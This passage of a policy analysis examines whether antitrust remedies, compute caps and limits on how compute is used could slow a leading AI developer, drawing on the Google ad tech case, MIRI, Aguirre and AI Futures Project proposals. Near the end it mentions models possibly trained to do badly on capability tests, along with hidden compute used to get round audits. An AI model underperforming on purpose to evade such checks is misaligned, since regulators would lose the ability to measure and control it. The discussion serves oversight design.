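The Justice Department and a group of states sued Google in January 2023 over the technology that publishers use to sell advertising space on their websites. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally acquired and kept monopolies in the markets for publisher ad servers, which manage a website's advertising space, and ad exchanges, which auction it. Google had tied the two by making publishers who wanted full access to its exchange, AdX, use its ad server, DFP. The government asked the court to order the sale of AdX, and possibly of DFP later. Brinkema refused that request on 2 September 2026, 44 months after the lawsuit began.

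If the two-firm example had begun on the day of the lawsuit, the leader would have pulled steadily further ahead at each stage.

| Stage | Months after filing | Leader's compute relative to its rival's |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit, January 2023 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Finding of liability, April 2025 | 27 | 3.8 |
| Remedies trial, September 2025 | 32 | 4.3 |
| Decision on remedies, September 2026 | 44 | 5.7 |
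| Behavioural remedies in full operation, December 2027 at the earliest | 59 | 8.2 |
| Completed sale, if the court had ordered one, 2031 to 2034 | 104 to 140 | 24 to 57 |

The later rows use Brinkema's estimates, as reported in National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case*. Google could implement the behavioural remedies within 15 months, while comparable technical migrations had taken five to eight years. Few companies could keep doubling their compute for that long, so the last row is only an illustration. Even the 44 months to the decision would be far too slow for a market where the top model has typically kept its lead for about seven weeks.

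Behavioural remedies can start sooner than a breakup if the company appeals. Digiday's *Why Google's ad business escaped a breakup* notes that a higher court would almost certainly have suspended a forced sale while Google appealed, possibly for years, whereas the behavioural rules could start to take effect within a year.

Behavioural remedies may also change more than their name suggests. Google must end the tie, give competing ad servers AdX bids on the same terms as its own and let publishers export their data. A monitor with access to Google's source code will oversee compliance for six years. The government's expert estimated that abolishing one of Google's pricing rules would reduce AdX's commission from 20% to about 16.6%. However, Montoya (2026) argues in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* that the ruling changes very little for Google's monopolies.

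By mid-November 2026 the parties were still working on the final judgment. The previous month, *DOJ, Google Differ On Ad Tech Fix Timing, Oversight* (Koenig, 2026) reported that they disagreed over how long Google should have to make the changes and who should monitor them. Google intends to appeal the finding of liability, according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*, and the Justice Department has left open an appeal against the refusal to order a break-up (Law360, *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*). Delay can continue even after a final order. Nearly a year after ordering Google to share search data with competitors, another judge complained that preparations were dragging on (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*).

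### Why courts refuse break-ups

Brinkema's reasoning would make it especially hard to break up a firm whose lead came from reinvestment. She followed the 2001 Microsoft decision, which requires a "significant causal connection" between the illegal conduct and the monopoly before a court may break up the firm. Google's position owed much to lawful causes, including demand from its search advertisers, acquisitions that regulators had cleared and sustained investment. A frontier developer that had broken the law could likewise argue that its lead owed much to its research spending, and the more of the lead that came from reinvestment, the weaker the case for a breakup would be.

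Brinkema also objected on practical grounds, because the government never found a credible buyer for AdX, which is embedded in more than 100 million lines of code. The European Commission, by contrast, held that only the sale of part of Google's services would solve the problem posed by the same conduct, according to Constantin (2026) in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*. Google had offered to sell AdX during the EU investigation but told the American court that the government's proposal was different, according to Outlook Business' *Google Wins US Ad Tech Antitrust Case, Avoids Forced AdX Sale*.

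This was the third time in a row that an American judge had refused to break up a large technology company. In the search case, a judge declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, citing growing competition from AI companies such as OpenAI. The FTC sued Meta in 2020 to make it sell Instagram and WhatsApp, but lost in 2025 because the judge found that Meta no longer had a monopoly, given competition from TikTok and others. Monopolisation cases against Amazon and Apple will not reach trial before 2027.

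Congress could pass a law that made break-ups easier, but the market might still become concentrated again, because a split does not remove the economies of scale that favoured a large firm. Suppose an authority divides the leader in the two-firm example into two companies with 100 units each, equal to the existing rival. If one successor then doubles its compute every year while the other two firms grow by 50%, it will be twice the size of each after about 29 months, which is less time than the advertising case took to reach a decision on remedies.

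Whether a break-up lasts depends on why the original firm grew faster. If it grew faster because it was larger, its successors may grow no faster than the rival, and the break-up could last. If the cause was a particular research team or a secret method, the successor that keeps it may pull away again. Both successors could start with the same model, since model weights are easy to copy, but an authority would have to divide the researchers, data centres and supply contracts between them.

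The cost of frontier models also limits how many successors can survive. In the previous section's example, a surplus of $120 billion a year supports at most four developers that each spend $30 billion on new models. If an authority split one of the four, the resulting five firms would together need $150 billion. At least one would have to stop developing frontier models, merge or rely on investors to cover its losses.

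The American telephone industry is a mixed precedent. In 1984 the government broke up AT&T, separating its long-distance business from seven regional companies. By the end of 2006, four of the seven and the long-distance business were again under one owner, which took the AT&T name. Two others had formed Verizon. But this took more than two decades, and regulators allowed the mergers that caused it. A ban on mergers could have prevented them, but it could not have stopped one successor from outgrowing the others.

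### Separation, neutrality and price regulation

Narechania and Sitaraman argue that antitrust cases come too late, since courts consider them one at a time and only after the harm. They add that courts have narrowed many of the relevant doctrines over forty years. They prefer rules that apply in advance, like those that govern railways, telephone networks and electricity companies. These include structural separation, duties to serve all customers on equal terms, interoperability and price regulation.

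Structural separation could bar a company from both running a large cloud business and developing frontier models. A cloud company with no models of its own would have less reason to deny compute to AI developers. But the rule would affect Google much more than OpenAI or Anthropic, which began as AI developers and bought compute from others. Slawson recounts that DeepMind sold itself to Google to secure compute, and separation could deprive it of cheap compute and Google's profits. If OpenAI or Anthropic were ahead, separation would weaken one of the leader's strongest rivals.

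Slawson proposes a less drastic remedy, "compute neutrality" laws, which would make a company that owns both a compute business and an AI business run the compute business as if its only aim were to profit from selling compute. Developers would have to disclose training results to help regulators detect favouritism. A company that kept giving compute to its own model long after the model had stopped improving would attract attention.

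A duty of neutrality would prevent a supplier from choosing the winner, but the leader could still get most of the compute. A neutral supplier sells to whoever pays most, and the developer with the highest revenue and the most willing investors can usually pay most. The duty therefore protects only rivals that can match the leader's price.

Price regulation would reduce the profits available for reinvestment, but it could hurt rivals more. In the previous section's cost example, a price of $50 gives the larger developer a profit of $2 billion a year and the smaller one a loss of $400 million. If a regulator limited the larger firm to $35 and the smaller had to match it to keep its customers, the larger would still earn $500 million and the smaller would lose $700 million. A special tax on the leader's profits would avoid this effect, and Slawson suggests a monopoly tax as a last resort against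 dominant platforms. But research spending usually counts as a cost, so a developer that reinvested everything might report little profit to tax.

### California's new law and the FTC's investigation

California's main antitrust statute, the Cartwright Act, has covered agreements between firms but not monopolisation by a single firm. The COMPETE Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, extends it to single firms from January 2027. National Law Review's *California's Monopolization Act Passes Go* (2026) explains that only the state's attorney general and district attorneys can enforce the new provisions and that they must prove "substantial market power", which the Act does not define. The Act directs courts to treat interpretations of other antitrust laws as "at most instructive". California judges could therefore take a broader view of liability for refusals to deal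 than the Supreme Court did in *Trinko*.

The new law is unlikely to apply to growth by reinvestment. Skadden's *Proposed Broad California Antitrust Legislation Moves Toward Full Senate Vote* (2026) describes amendments that narrowed the bill and added a finding that a business may lawfully obtain and maintain monopoly power. CalMatters' *Newsom signs anti-monopoly bill after bruising legislative battle* (2026) reports that some of the law's biggest supporters consider it a hollow victory. Fines would mean little to a frontier developer, and a court order to change its conduct would matter more. The Cartwright Act allows fines of up to $6 million per violation, less than an hour's revenue at the $65 billion annual rate Reuters reported for Anthropic.

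The FTC's 2026 investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies mainly concerns consumer protection. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* cites a person with knowledge of the inquiry, who said the agency would examine unfair and deceptive practices, and probably also harm from AI systems that escape their developers' control. The FTC plans to demand information from the companies and seek testimony from their top executives. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, distinguishes this investigation from the agency's earlier study of cloud partnerships, which concerned competition.

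The FTC conducted that earlier study under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information from companies without first suspecting them of breaking the law. It could use the same power to collect comparable figures on R&D compute and internal model use from every frontier developer. Neither the FTC nor the Justice Department would have to prove a monopoly to find out whether one developer was widening its lead.

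## How would a cap on compute work?

A compute cap could stop a leading developer from turning its revenue into more computing power, something competition law rarely does. Its effect on the lead would depend on what it limits. A government could limit a single training run, the total compute a company controls, the company's share of all compute or the rate at which its compute grows. It could also set a total for the whole country and let companies trade permits within it. Most published proposals are safety measures that would limit every developer alike, and some would preserve the leader's advantage.

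### Five kinds of cap

The table shows the ratio between the firms' total compute under different rules in the two-firm example. The leader starts with 200 units and doubles every year, while the rival starts with 100 and grows by 50% a year.

| Rule | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 2 | 2.67 | 3.56 | 4.74 | 6.32 |
| Ceiling on each training run | 2 | 2.67 | 3.56 | 4.74 | 6.32 |
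| Ceiling of 400 units per company | 2 | 2.67 | 1.78 | 1.19 | 1 |
| No company above 60% of all compute | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| No company growing faster than 50% a year | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A ceiling on training runs doesn't limit a firm's total compute, but it can equalise the models. Suppose each firm puts 10% of its compute into its largest run. In year 3 that would be 160 units for the leader and about 34 for the rival. If the law allows only 30, both firms train with 30, and the leader loses the roughly 10-point advantage on the Epoch index that its extra training compute would have given it. But the leader still has 1,570 units for running experiments, serving customers and running copies of AI researchers, while the rival has 307.5.

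A cap of 400 units per company stops the leader's growth after one year, while the rival keeps growing and catches up in the fourth year. A cap also limits the cost of staying at the frontier, so the market can support more developers. If a cap cut each developer's spending from $30 billion a year to $10 billion, the market in the earlier example would support twelve developers instead of four, though less capable models might earn less.

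The leader can respond to a cap by moving compute from customers to research. In year 3 it has 400 units of compute and the rival has 337.5. If both use half for R&D, the leader has about 1.2 times the rival's R&D compute. If the leader raises its share to three-quarters, the ratio rises to almost 1.8. Only a rule on how compute is used could prevent this.

A 60% share limit lets the leader have at most 1.5 units for each of the rival's. The leader starts with 67% of the total, so it must either sell the rival 20 units (leaving the two with 180 and 120) or stop buying for about eight months while the rival catches up. After that, the leader can grow only as fast as the rival. The lead remains but no longer reinforces itself. With more developers in the market, the limit would have to be much lower. A developer with 25% of all compute would be well within a 60% limit even if its nearest rival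 had only 5%.

If the leader and its rival both grow at a common ceiling of 50% a year, the leader continues to have twice as much compute as the rival, and the absolute gap keeps growing. To narrow the lead, the government would have to set a lower ceiling for the leader than for the rival. If the leader were limited to 25% a year while the rival still grew at 50%, the leader would go from 200 units to 391 by year 3 and have less than 1.2 times as much compute as the rival.

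The effect of tradable permits depends on who receives them and who can afford more. Suppose the government issues permits for 450 units of compute in year 1, when the firms would otherwise have 550. If it allocates them in proportion to existing compute, the leader gets 300 and the rival 150. If it gives each firm 225, the rival may have enough money to use only 150, and would then sell the other 75 permits to the leader. Each firm would end up with the same compute as under the proportional allocation, but the rival could spend the leader's payment on catching up. As with compute neutrality, the leader can usually outbid its rivals, so a government that wanted to narrow the lead would also have to limit how many permits one company could hold.

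### What the main proposals would do to a lead

In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty that would regulate AI systems developed with more than 10^21 FLOP and ban those above 10^24. The ban covers possession and use as well as development, so developers would have to withdraw GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and every larger model. This would erase most of the leader's advantage in existing models.

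Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose the same limit of 10^24 FLOP for new training runs in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), but would let people keep using current AI. MIRI argues that superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could cause human extinction. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Any cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, would have to be at a monitored site. A cluster of 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half its theoretical speed, it would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24.

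The largest training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times the MIRI limit. A newcomer could not legally train a model on that scale, and the agreement also restricts research that might let a newcomer get similar results with less compute. Whoever had the best model when the agreement took effect would probably keep that advantage for as long as the agreement lasted.

Anthony Aguirre suggests much higher limits in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*. No AI model could use more than 10^27 FLOP in total, about twice the largest runs of 2025, or run faster than 10^20 FLOP per second. About 100,000 H100s at half their theoretical speed would reach the speed limit, and would reach the total compute limit in just under four months. Developers would have to report any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second. The limits apply to each model, not each company, so a leader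 could still own more compute and run more models than its rivals.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Each country has a cap, and the market sets the price of permits. According to a review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, countries limit the growth of their compute and robot production to a factor of four each year. In 2032 the US cap is 5 billion H100-equivalents and 80 million robots, and a permit for one robot costs about $200,000. However, Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with the scenario's co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, give a growth limit of one doubling a year. Over three years, quadrupling annually would multiply output by 64, while doubling annually would multiply it by eight.

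Countries would struggle to agree on how to divide the total. The reviewer expects the robot quotas to cause the worst dispute, because equal quotas per person would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to quotas based on existing numbers. For compute, where the United States is ahead, each country would probably take the opposite side. Within a country, a national cap would not stop the largest developer from buying most of the permits. *AI 2040* relies mainly on publishing all AI research to let other companies catch up.

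*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes rewarding efficiency because the industry's reliance on scale has marginalised academics and smaller companies. An efficient small firm could sell the permits it didn't need but, as in the 450-unit example, it would gain money while the leader would still have the compute.

AI Futures Project argues that a government cannot easily use a compute cap to punish a company it dislikes, because the cap applies equally to every frontier developer. A cap that only the leader has reached offers less protection against this, since officials could set it to target that company.

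### The closest legal precedent

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US government issued a rule limiting how much compute most countries could import. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports. The rule divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 allies could buy advanced chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy practically none. Most other countries were in a middle group, each with a fixed quota.

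| Buyer | Limit |
|---|---|
| Each country in the middle group | About 50,000 H100-equivalents in total for 2025 to 2027 |
| A company with approval for one middle-group country | About 320,000 H100-equivalents in that country by the end of 2027 |
| A US or allied company with general approval | At most 25% of its AI compute outside the United States and its allies, and at most 7% in any one middle-group country |
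| A US company with general approval | In addition, at least 50% of its AI compute in the United States |
| A small buyer | About 1,700 H100-equivalents a year, which did not count towards the country's quota |

These percentages would not have slowed an American leader. With 200 units of compute, it could have put up to 14 in any one middle-group country and 50 in all of them together, as long as it kept 100 at home. If it had doubled its compute, all three numbers would have doubled too. A developer in the middle group faced fixed limits, so it would have fallen further behind. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* infers that one aim was to concentrate the training of large frontier models in the United States and trusted partner countries.

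The rule still shows how a law can define a compute quota. It counted chips by their "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with, so different chips could count towards the same quota. The limits also depended on where a company's ultimate parent had its headquarters, so a foreign developer could not escape them by setting up an American subsidiary.

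The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. BIS argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with countries in the middle group. Because the quotas never operated, they provide no evidence of how well such limits work. Evasion would have been a problem. Egan (2025), in a report for the Center for a New American Security, discusses chip smuggling to China, and CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* notes that each new data centre abroad is another place from which chips could be diverted. Cloud companies choose sites for cheap power and financial incentives and give little weight to national security.

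Export law would not let BIS limit what an American company buys at home. The AI Futures Project suggests that the government could limit the supply of compute using the Defense Production Act, which gives the president some control over industry. A lasting cap on individual companies would probably need a new law.

### Counting a company's compute

A regulator could start with a register that records the owner and location of every advanced chip. Few companies make these chips, so the register could begin at the factory. For chips already in use, Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, compulsory reports, electricity data, surprise inspections and intelligence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares inspections, which could begin immediately but require access to data centres, with chips that report their own location. Rodriguez and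 Cox cite Kokotajlo's estimate that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that companies could declare.

Electricity provides a check on these declarations. An H100, with its share of servers and cooling, needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so a 140-megawatt data centre cannot run many more than 100,000 of them. A cap set in megawatts would be easy to check but would loosen as chips improved. If operations per watt doubled every two years, a firm at a 400-unit limit would have 800 units of compute two years later without using more power. A cap set in FLOP per second avoids this problem, but the regulator must then know which chips are in the building.

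Ownership is a poor basis for a cap because OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute. A limit on ownership would restrict Google and leave them almost untouched. It would also count chips that a cloud company rents to other developers. A better definition is

counted compute = chips owned − chips leased to independent companies + chips rented + affiliates' compute.

A developer that owns 250 units, leases out 50 of them, rents 150 and has an affiliate with 100 would have a total of 450, which would put it over a 400-unit ceiling even though it owns only 250. The regulator would also have to decide who controls the compute when a cloud company runs a developer's model for its own customers. If those chips did not count toward the developer's total, the leader could move all its customer business to a cloud partner and use its full allowance for research.

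The definition of an affiliate matters just as much, because a leader could fund a formally independent laboratory, let it run experiments and receive the results. Board rights, exclusive contracts and shared research should therefore count as evidence of control, along with majority ownership. Ceilings on training runs have a similar weakness, because a developer could divide the work between partners or omit the compute used to generate training data from its count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all of a project's compute and notes that developers have no standard method for doing so.

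A cap on training runs requires more intrusive checks than a cap on a company's total compute, because inspectors must know what the chips are doing. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes equipment that would sample records from a data centre and trace each of a model's calculations to specific hardware at a specific time.

Small measurement errors do not matter much for a limit on a company's total compute. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their compute in chip-hours, convert different chips to a common unit and submit to audits. They think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. With a ceiling of 400 units, a company could then exceed it by 24 units, which would give it 1.06 times the compute of a company exactly at the ceiling.

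Hidden compute is a more serious problem. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company can get round almost any restriction on AI research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. However, hiding enough compute to change a lead is harder than hiding enough to break a safety ban. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by an *AI 2040* co-author, cites an estimate that a competent secret Chinese project could divert 0.5% of the world's compute. That might be enough to train a dangerous model, but it would hardly change the ratio of compute between two large developers.

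The most direct sanction against a company that exceeds its limit would be to forbid chipmakers and cloud companies from supplying it with more compute until it was back under the limit. Aguirre also suggests chips that need regular permission to keep working, which a regulator could switch off by withholding permission. But a faulty permission system or a hostile government could then shut down lawful services too.

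### Better algorithms

A fixed cap becomes weaker as developers learn to do more with each chip. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that once took 10^24 FLOP to train would take about 1.2 × 10^22 after four years, which 16 H100s could perform in nine days. Aguirre accepts that the limits may have to come down, or be replaced by rules based on risk or capability. Miotti and Wasil's treaty would require its threshold to be reviewed every year. Scher and colleagues would go further and prohibit research that advances frontier AI, using interviews and whistleblowers to detect violations. They think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Such a ban would interrupt the research loop directly, but governments would have to supervise what scientists study.

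Better algorithms change the ratio between two developers only if one improves faster than the other. Suppose both firms have reached the 400-unit ceiling, and the leader triples its efficiency each year while the rival doubles its own. After two years the leader gets 2.25 times as much from the same compute, a larger advantage than it started with. The ceiling makes the leader less likely to improve faster, because it no longer has extra compute for experiments. It could still do so if it has better researchers or keeps an important method secret.

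A limit on capability would cover improvements from both sources. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. He gave no figure, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Later that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation. The measures from it that Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists include risk assessments, independent testing and waiting periods, but no limit on a company's total compute.

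### Late caps and foreign rivals

A late cap can protect the leader. If the common growth ceiling takes effect in year 3, it freezes the ratio at 4.74 rather than 2. If the government instead imposes a ceiling of 1,600 units that year, the rival needs almost four more years to catch up, and the leader can meanwhile use its advantage to improve its algorithms and attract customers.

Supporters of a cap can reply that the government could set it below the amount of compute the leader already has and make the leader sell the excess. This would be a structural remedy, but much simpler than the break-ups that American courts have refused to order, because another developer can use a data centre once the leader has removed its software and data. Buyers would also be easy to find while compute is scarce.

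Foreign competition is a harder problem. A foreign developer that starts with 100 units and doubles them every year will have 800 after three years, twice what a 400-unit cap would allow an American developer. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. AI Futures Project estimates the current American lead at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up, because much of its progress depends on American models and algorithms.

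Both estimates assume a complete halt, and a ceiling on each company would sacrifice much less. Five American developers with 400 units each would have 2,000 between them, although none could run as large an experiment as a foreign firm with 800 could. The government could raise the ceiling whenever a foreign developer came close to it, but the protection domestic rivals received would then depend on foreign growth. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. The ceiling would have to include compute that American companies control abroad, or they could avoid it by building in another country.

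### When a cap ends

If a ceiling on training runs lasts three years and both firms keep buying chips, the leader will have 1,600 units ready for a much larger run when it ends. Kokotajlo warns that if an international agreement broke down, developers could resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as they would have had without the agreement. Critics call this stored compute "dry tinder". The review of *AI 2040* discusses Tom Davidson's concern that it could cause AI to improve itself explosively where a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented it. The reviewer replies that safety researchers would have learned more by then, which might outweigh the danger from greater speed.

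*AI 2040* proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the agreement collapsed, each country would destroy its own data centres before the other could seize them. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi quotes a sceptic who cannot imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres.

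In his post, the co-author guesses that a slowdown enforced only by harsh compute caps has a 50% chance of leading to a great future, compared with 95% for a well-executed version of the plan and 20% for no slowdown. He prefers the plan partly because crude caps leave no room for large safety experiments. He also cites a colleague's estimate that any international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously weakening within ten years.

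A cap on total compute creates much less of this danger than a cap on training runs, because a leader at its 400-unit cap has no idle chips of its own. The leader may still have the money to rent any chips that cloud companies have bought in the meantime. The government could therefore raise the cap gradually, for example by 50% a year, a rate the rival has already shown it can match.

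## Could limits on how compute is used slow the leader?

A government could limit how much compute developers use to improve their AI without limiting how much they own. AI Futures Project proposed several such limits in August 2026. These limits would probably slow every frontier developer, but holding each one to the same percentage of its compute would do little to narrow a lead.

### Compute reserved for customers

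The simplest rule would let developers use their compute only for external inference, leaving idle whatever customers did not need. This amounts to a pause in training. AI Futures Project sees it as a stopgap until the government is ready to let training resume under other rules. During the pause, engineers could still find more efficient ways to run existing models, and companies might stockpile training data for later.

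The longer-term version would require a company to use a minimum share of its compute, for example 70%, for external inference, meaning serving customers. Auditors with the same access as a privileged employee would check that the compute reported as serving customers is used that way. If the penalties were harsh enough, staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be sufficient.

A developer could still use its customers to improve its models. It might sell access to an outside company that uses the model to produce synthetic data, selects the best results and sells them back. The compute would count as external inference, but the data would go into the next model. The developer could also train on its records of customers' requests. AI Futures Project would therefore bar developers from buying AI-generated data or training on customer data. Auditors would have to check what goes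 into each training run as well as what the chips are doing.

These two bans would have opposite effects on a lead. The ban on customer data would remove the leader's modest advantage from having more users. But the ban on buying AI-generated data would also stop rivals from distilling the leader's models, and distillation helps them catch up.

### Compute reserved for published safety research

AI Futures Project would also require developers to use at least 25% of their compute for safety research, or donate it to non-profits that do such research. A company might label capability work as safety work, and a regulator would struggle to tell them apart because most projects contain some of each. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi likes the idea of a safety minimum but sees the same problem.

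The proposed solution is to make companies publish the results and most of the code. Auditors would then mainly check that the work was public. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

Too much openness could make the research less useful, because companies would avoid running safety experiments on their best systems if they had to publish how those systems work. AI Futures Project would allow exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask the auditors for further redactions. The auditors would see the full records and make sure any progress in capabilities was published. The minimum would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies spent it all on capabilities, and rise to 25% once the system worked. Alternatively, companies could keep the research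 private while auditors judged its purpose and estimated how much it would improve their models.

### What auditors could miss

The two minimums together leave only 5% of compute for making models more capable, so small errors matter a great deal. Dean and Larsen expect a 6% margin of error even with strong auditing. If a company could disguise that much of its total compute, it would have 11% for capability research, more than twice the legal amount. In the two-firm example, the leader would have 22 units for this research, while an honest rival would have 5. The same error would matter much less under the inference minimum alone, where it would raise the leader's remaining compute from 60 units to 72.

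Auditors also need access that a company cannot withdraw. Commenters on the AI Futures Project proposals pointed out that METR's employee-level access at Anthropic is voluntary, so the company could end it if an audit threatened to restrict training. Bank examiners, by contrast, have a legal right of entry.

AI Futures Project believes the US government could require pacing now with little preparation. One reader disagreed, because no federal statute mentions how companies allocate compute. The Defense Production Act exists to increase industrial production, so courts might reject its use to restrict data centres. The same reader estimated that a new law and the rules under it would take four to six years, but another replied that Congress had passed emergency laws within days. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends technical preparation in the meantime, including building a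 data centre that lets outsiders verify how its chips are used.

### What the model projects for the pace

The AI Futures Project simulated these minimums with its own model of AI progress. The rules start when companies reach the "Automated Coder" milestone, the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI. The team's median estimates for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. The simulation allocates the remaining 5% of compute to capability research and assumes that discoveries from safety research are worth another 5%.

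In the simulation, progress slows, but most of the extra time comes while AI is still relatively weak. AI Futures Project considers this a drawback because going too fast is riskier later, when more capable AI could also make better use of the extra time for safety research.

These projections depend on the team's hard-to-test assumptions about how AI speeds up research, and no frontier developer has operated under such a rule. *When AI Builds AI*, CSET's report on an expert workshop, found no consensus on whether progress is more likely to accelerate or level off, and warned that new data might not settle the matter.

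A large cut in compute may not slow research by the same factor. Suppose a company used half its compute for R&D and now has the equivalent of 10% for it, a fivefold reduction. If each 1% change in compute changes research output by about 0.6% (an invented figure), output falls by a factor of 5^0.6, or about 2.6.

The limit also weakens as the company grows. If its total compute doubles every year, it will regain its former R&D compute in about 2.3 years, while a rival that grows by 50% a year will need almost four. The government would therefore have to keep raising the minimums. AI Futures Project suggests adjusting them according to measured capability, using something like the Epoch index with some private tests. Companies might train their models to do badly on these tests. Auditors could look for signs of this in the company's research records, or give a model extra training on research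 tasks to reveal its full ability.

### What the minimums do to a lead

A rule requiring firms to use at least 70% of their compute for external inference leaves the two firms in the example with 60 and 30 units for everything else. The ratio is still two to one, and it reaches 4.74 in year 3, as it would without the rule. Both firms do less research than they otherwise would.

The extra sales could even help the leader grow. Suppose both firms previously used half their compute to serve customers, and each unit sold pays for 0.7 new units a year at the leader but only 0.4 at the rival, because customers pay more for the better model. Without the rule, sales would take the leader from 200 to 270 units in a year and the rival from 100 to 120, a ratio of 2.25. With the rule, the leader would have 298 and the rival 128, a ratio of 2.33. The effect is small and could disappear if the extra supply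 pushed down prices, or if investors became less willing to fund compute that a company is not allowed to use for research.

Newcomers could suffer more, because they often do research before they have many customers. A newcomer might have 100 units of compute but only enough customers to use 20. Under a 70% rule, it could use fewer than 9 units for anything else, even if idle chips did not count towards its total. It would have to leave the remaining units, more than 70, idle or lease them out. The law could avoid this by exempting small developers.

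Published safety research is more likely to narrow the lead. If each firm can use 5% of its compute for capability research, the leader has 10 units and the rival has 5. AI Futures Project's assumption implies that discoveries from safety research are worth another 10 units to the leader and 5 to the rival. If the findings stay private, the ratio remains two to one. If both firms publish them and can make full use of each other's, the leader has the equivalent of 25 units and the rival 20, a ratio of 1.25. This is an upper limit on the benefit, since the rival would still need its own compute to train models using the leader's ideas.

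### A rate that rises with size

A government that wanted to narrow the lead could require companies with more compute to devote a higher minimum percentage of it to external inference, as income tax rates rise with income. This would extend the AI Futures Project proposal, which uses the same percentages for every frontier company.

Suppose developers must reserve 70% of their first 100 units of compute for customers and 90% of anything above that. The leader would have 40 units left at the start and the rival 30. A stricter version would reserve everything above 200 units for customers. The table shows the compute left for other uses, with the leader's figure first.

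| Rule | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Ratio in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of all compute | 60 and 30 | 120 and 45 | 240 and 67.5 | 480 and 101 | 4.74 |
| 70% up to 100 units, 90% above | 40 and 30 | 60 and 35 | 100 and 42.5 | 180 and 54 | 3.35 |
| The same, but 100% above 200 units | 40 and 30 | 40 and 35 | 40 and 40 | 40 and 40 | 1 |

The 90% rate narrows the lead at once, but the ratio starts to rise again because both firms are soon well into the higher band. Only the 100% rate prevents this, and it works as a ceiling on research compute. Unlike a ceiling on owned compute, it would let the leader keep buying chips to serve more customers. It would also give the leader a reason to split into several companies that each qualified for the lower rates, so the regulator would again have to count its affiliates' compute.

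Limits on use also leave a company with other chips that it could switch to research if the rules collapsed, a problem known as "dry tinder". In year 3, a 5% limit would let the leader use 80 of its 1,600 units for capability research, and moving half of the total to research would raise that tenfold, to 800. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* adds that unused algorithms accumulate too, so a company that broke the rules could gain a large advantage almost immediately. However, switching chips to research would take service away from the company's customers, which would reduce its revenue and make the change hard to hide.

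### Only older models for research

Under the model-age rule, an AI model could help with AI research only if its training had ended at least nine months earlier. Auditors would have to examine each model's work to decide whether it was helping with AI research. AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. Companies could also be required to do all their safety research on their transparent safety compute, so that auditors would not have to separate it from capability work elsewhere.

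In the project's simulations, this rule allows faster progress than the compute minimums while AI is relatively weak and slower progress once it is strong. The nine-month delay is fixed, but the faster AI improves, the further a nine-month-old model falls behind. At 14 Epoch index points a year, it is 10.5 points behind the newest model. If each point raises research effort by 9%, as estimated earlier, the newest model would produce about 2.5 times as much research effort as the older one. If progress doubled to 28 points a year, the older model would be 21 points behind, and the newest would produce about six times as much. People who doubt that AI will greatly accelerate research have less reason to object, because if they are right, the rule would slow research only a little.

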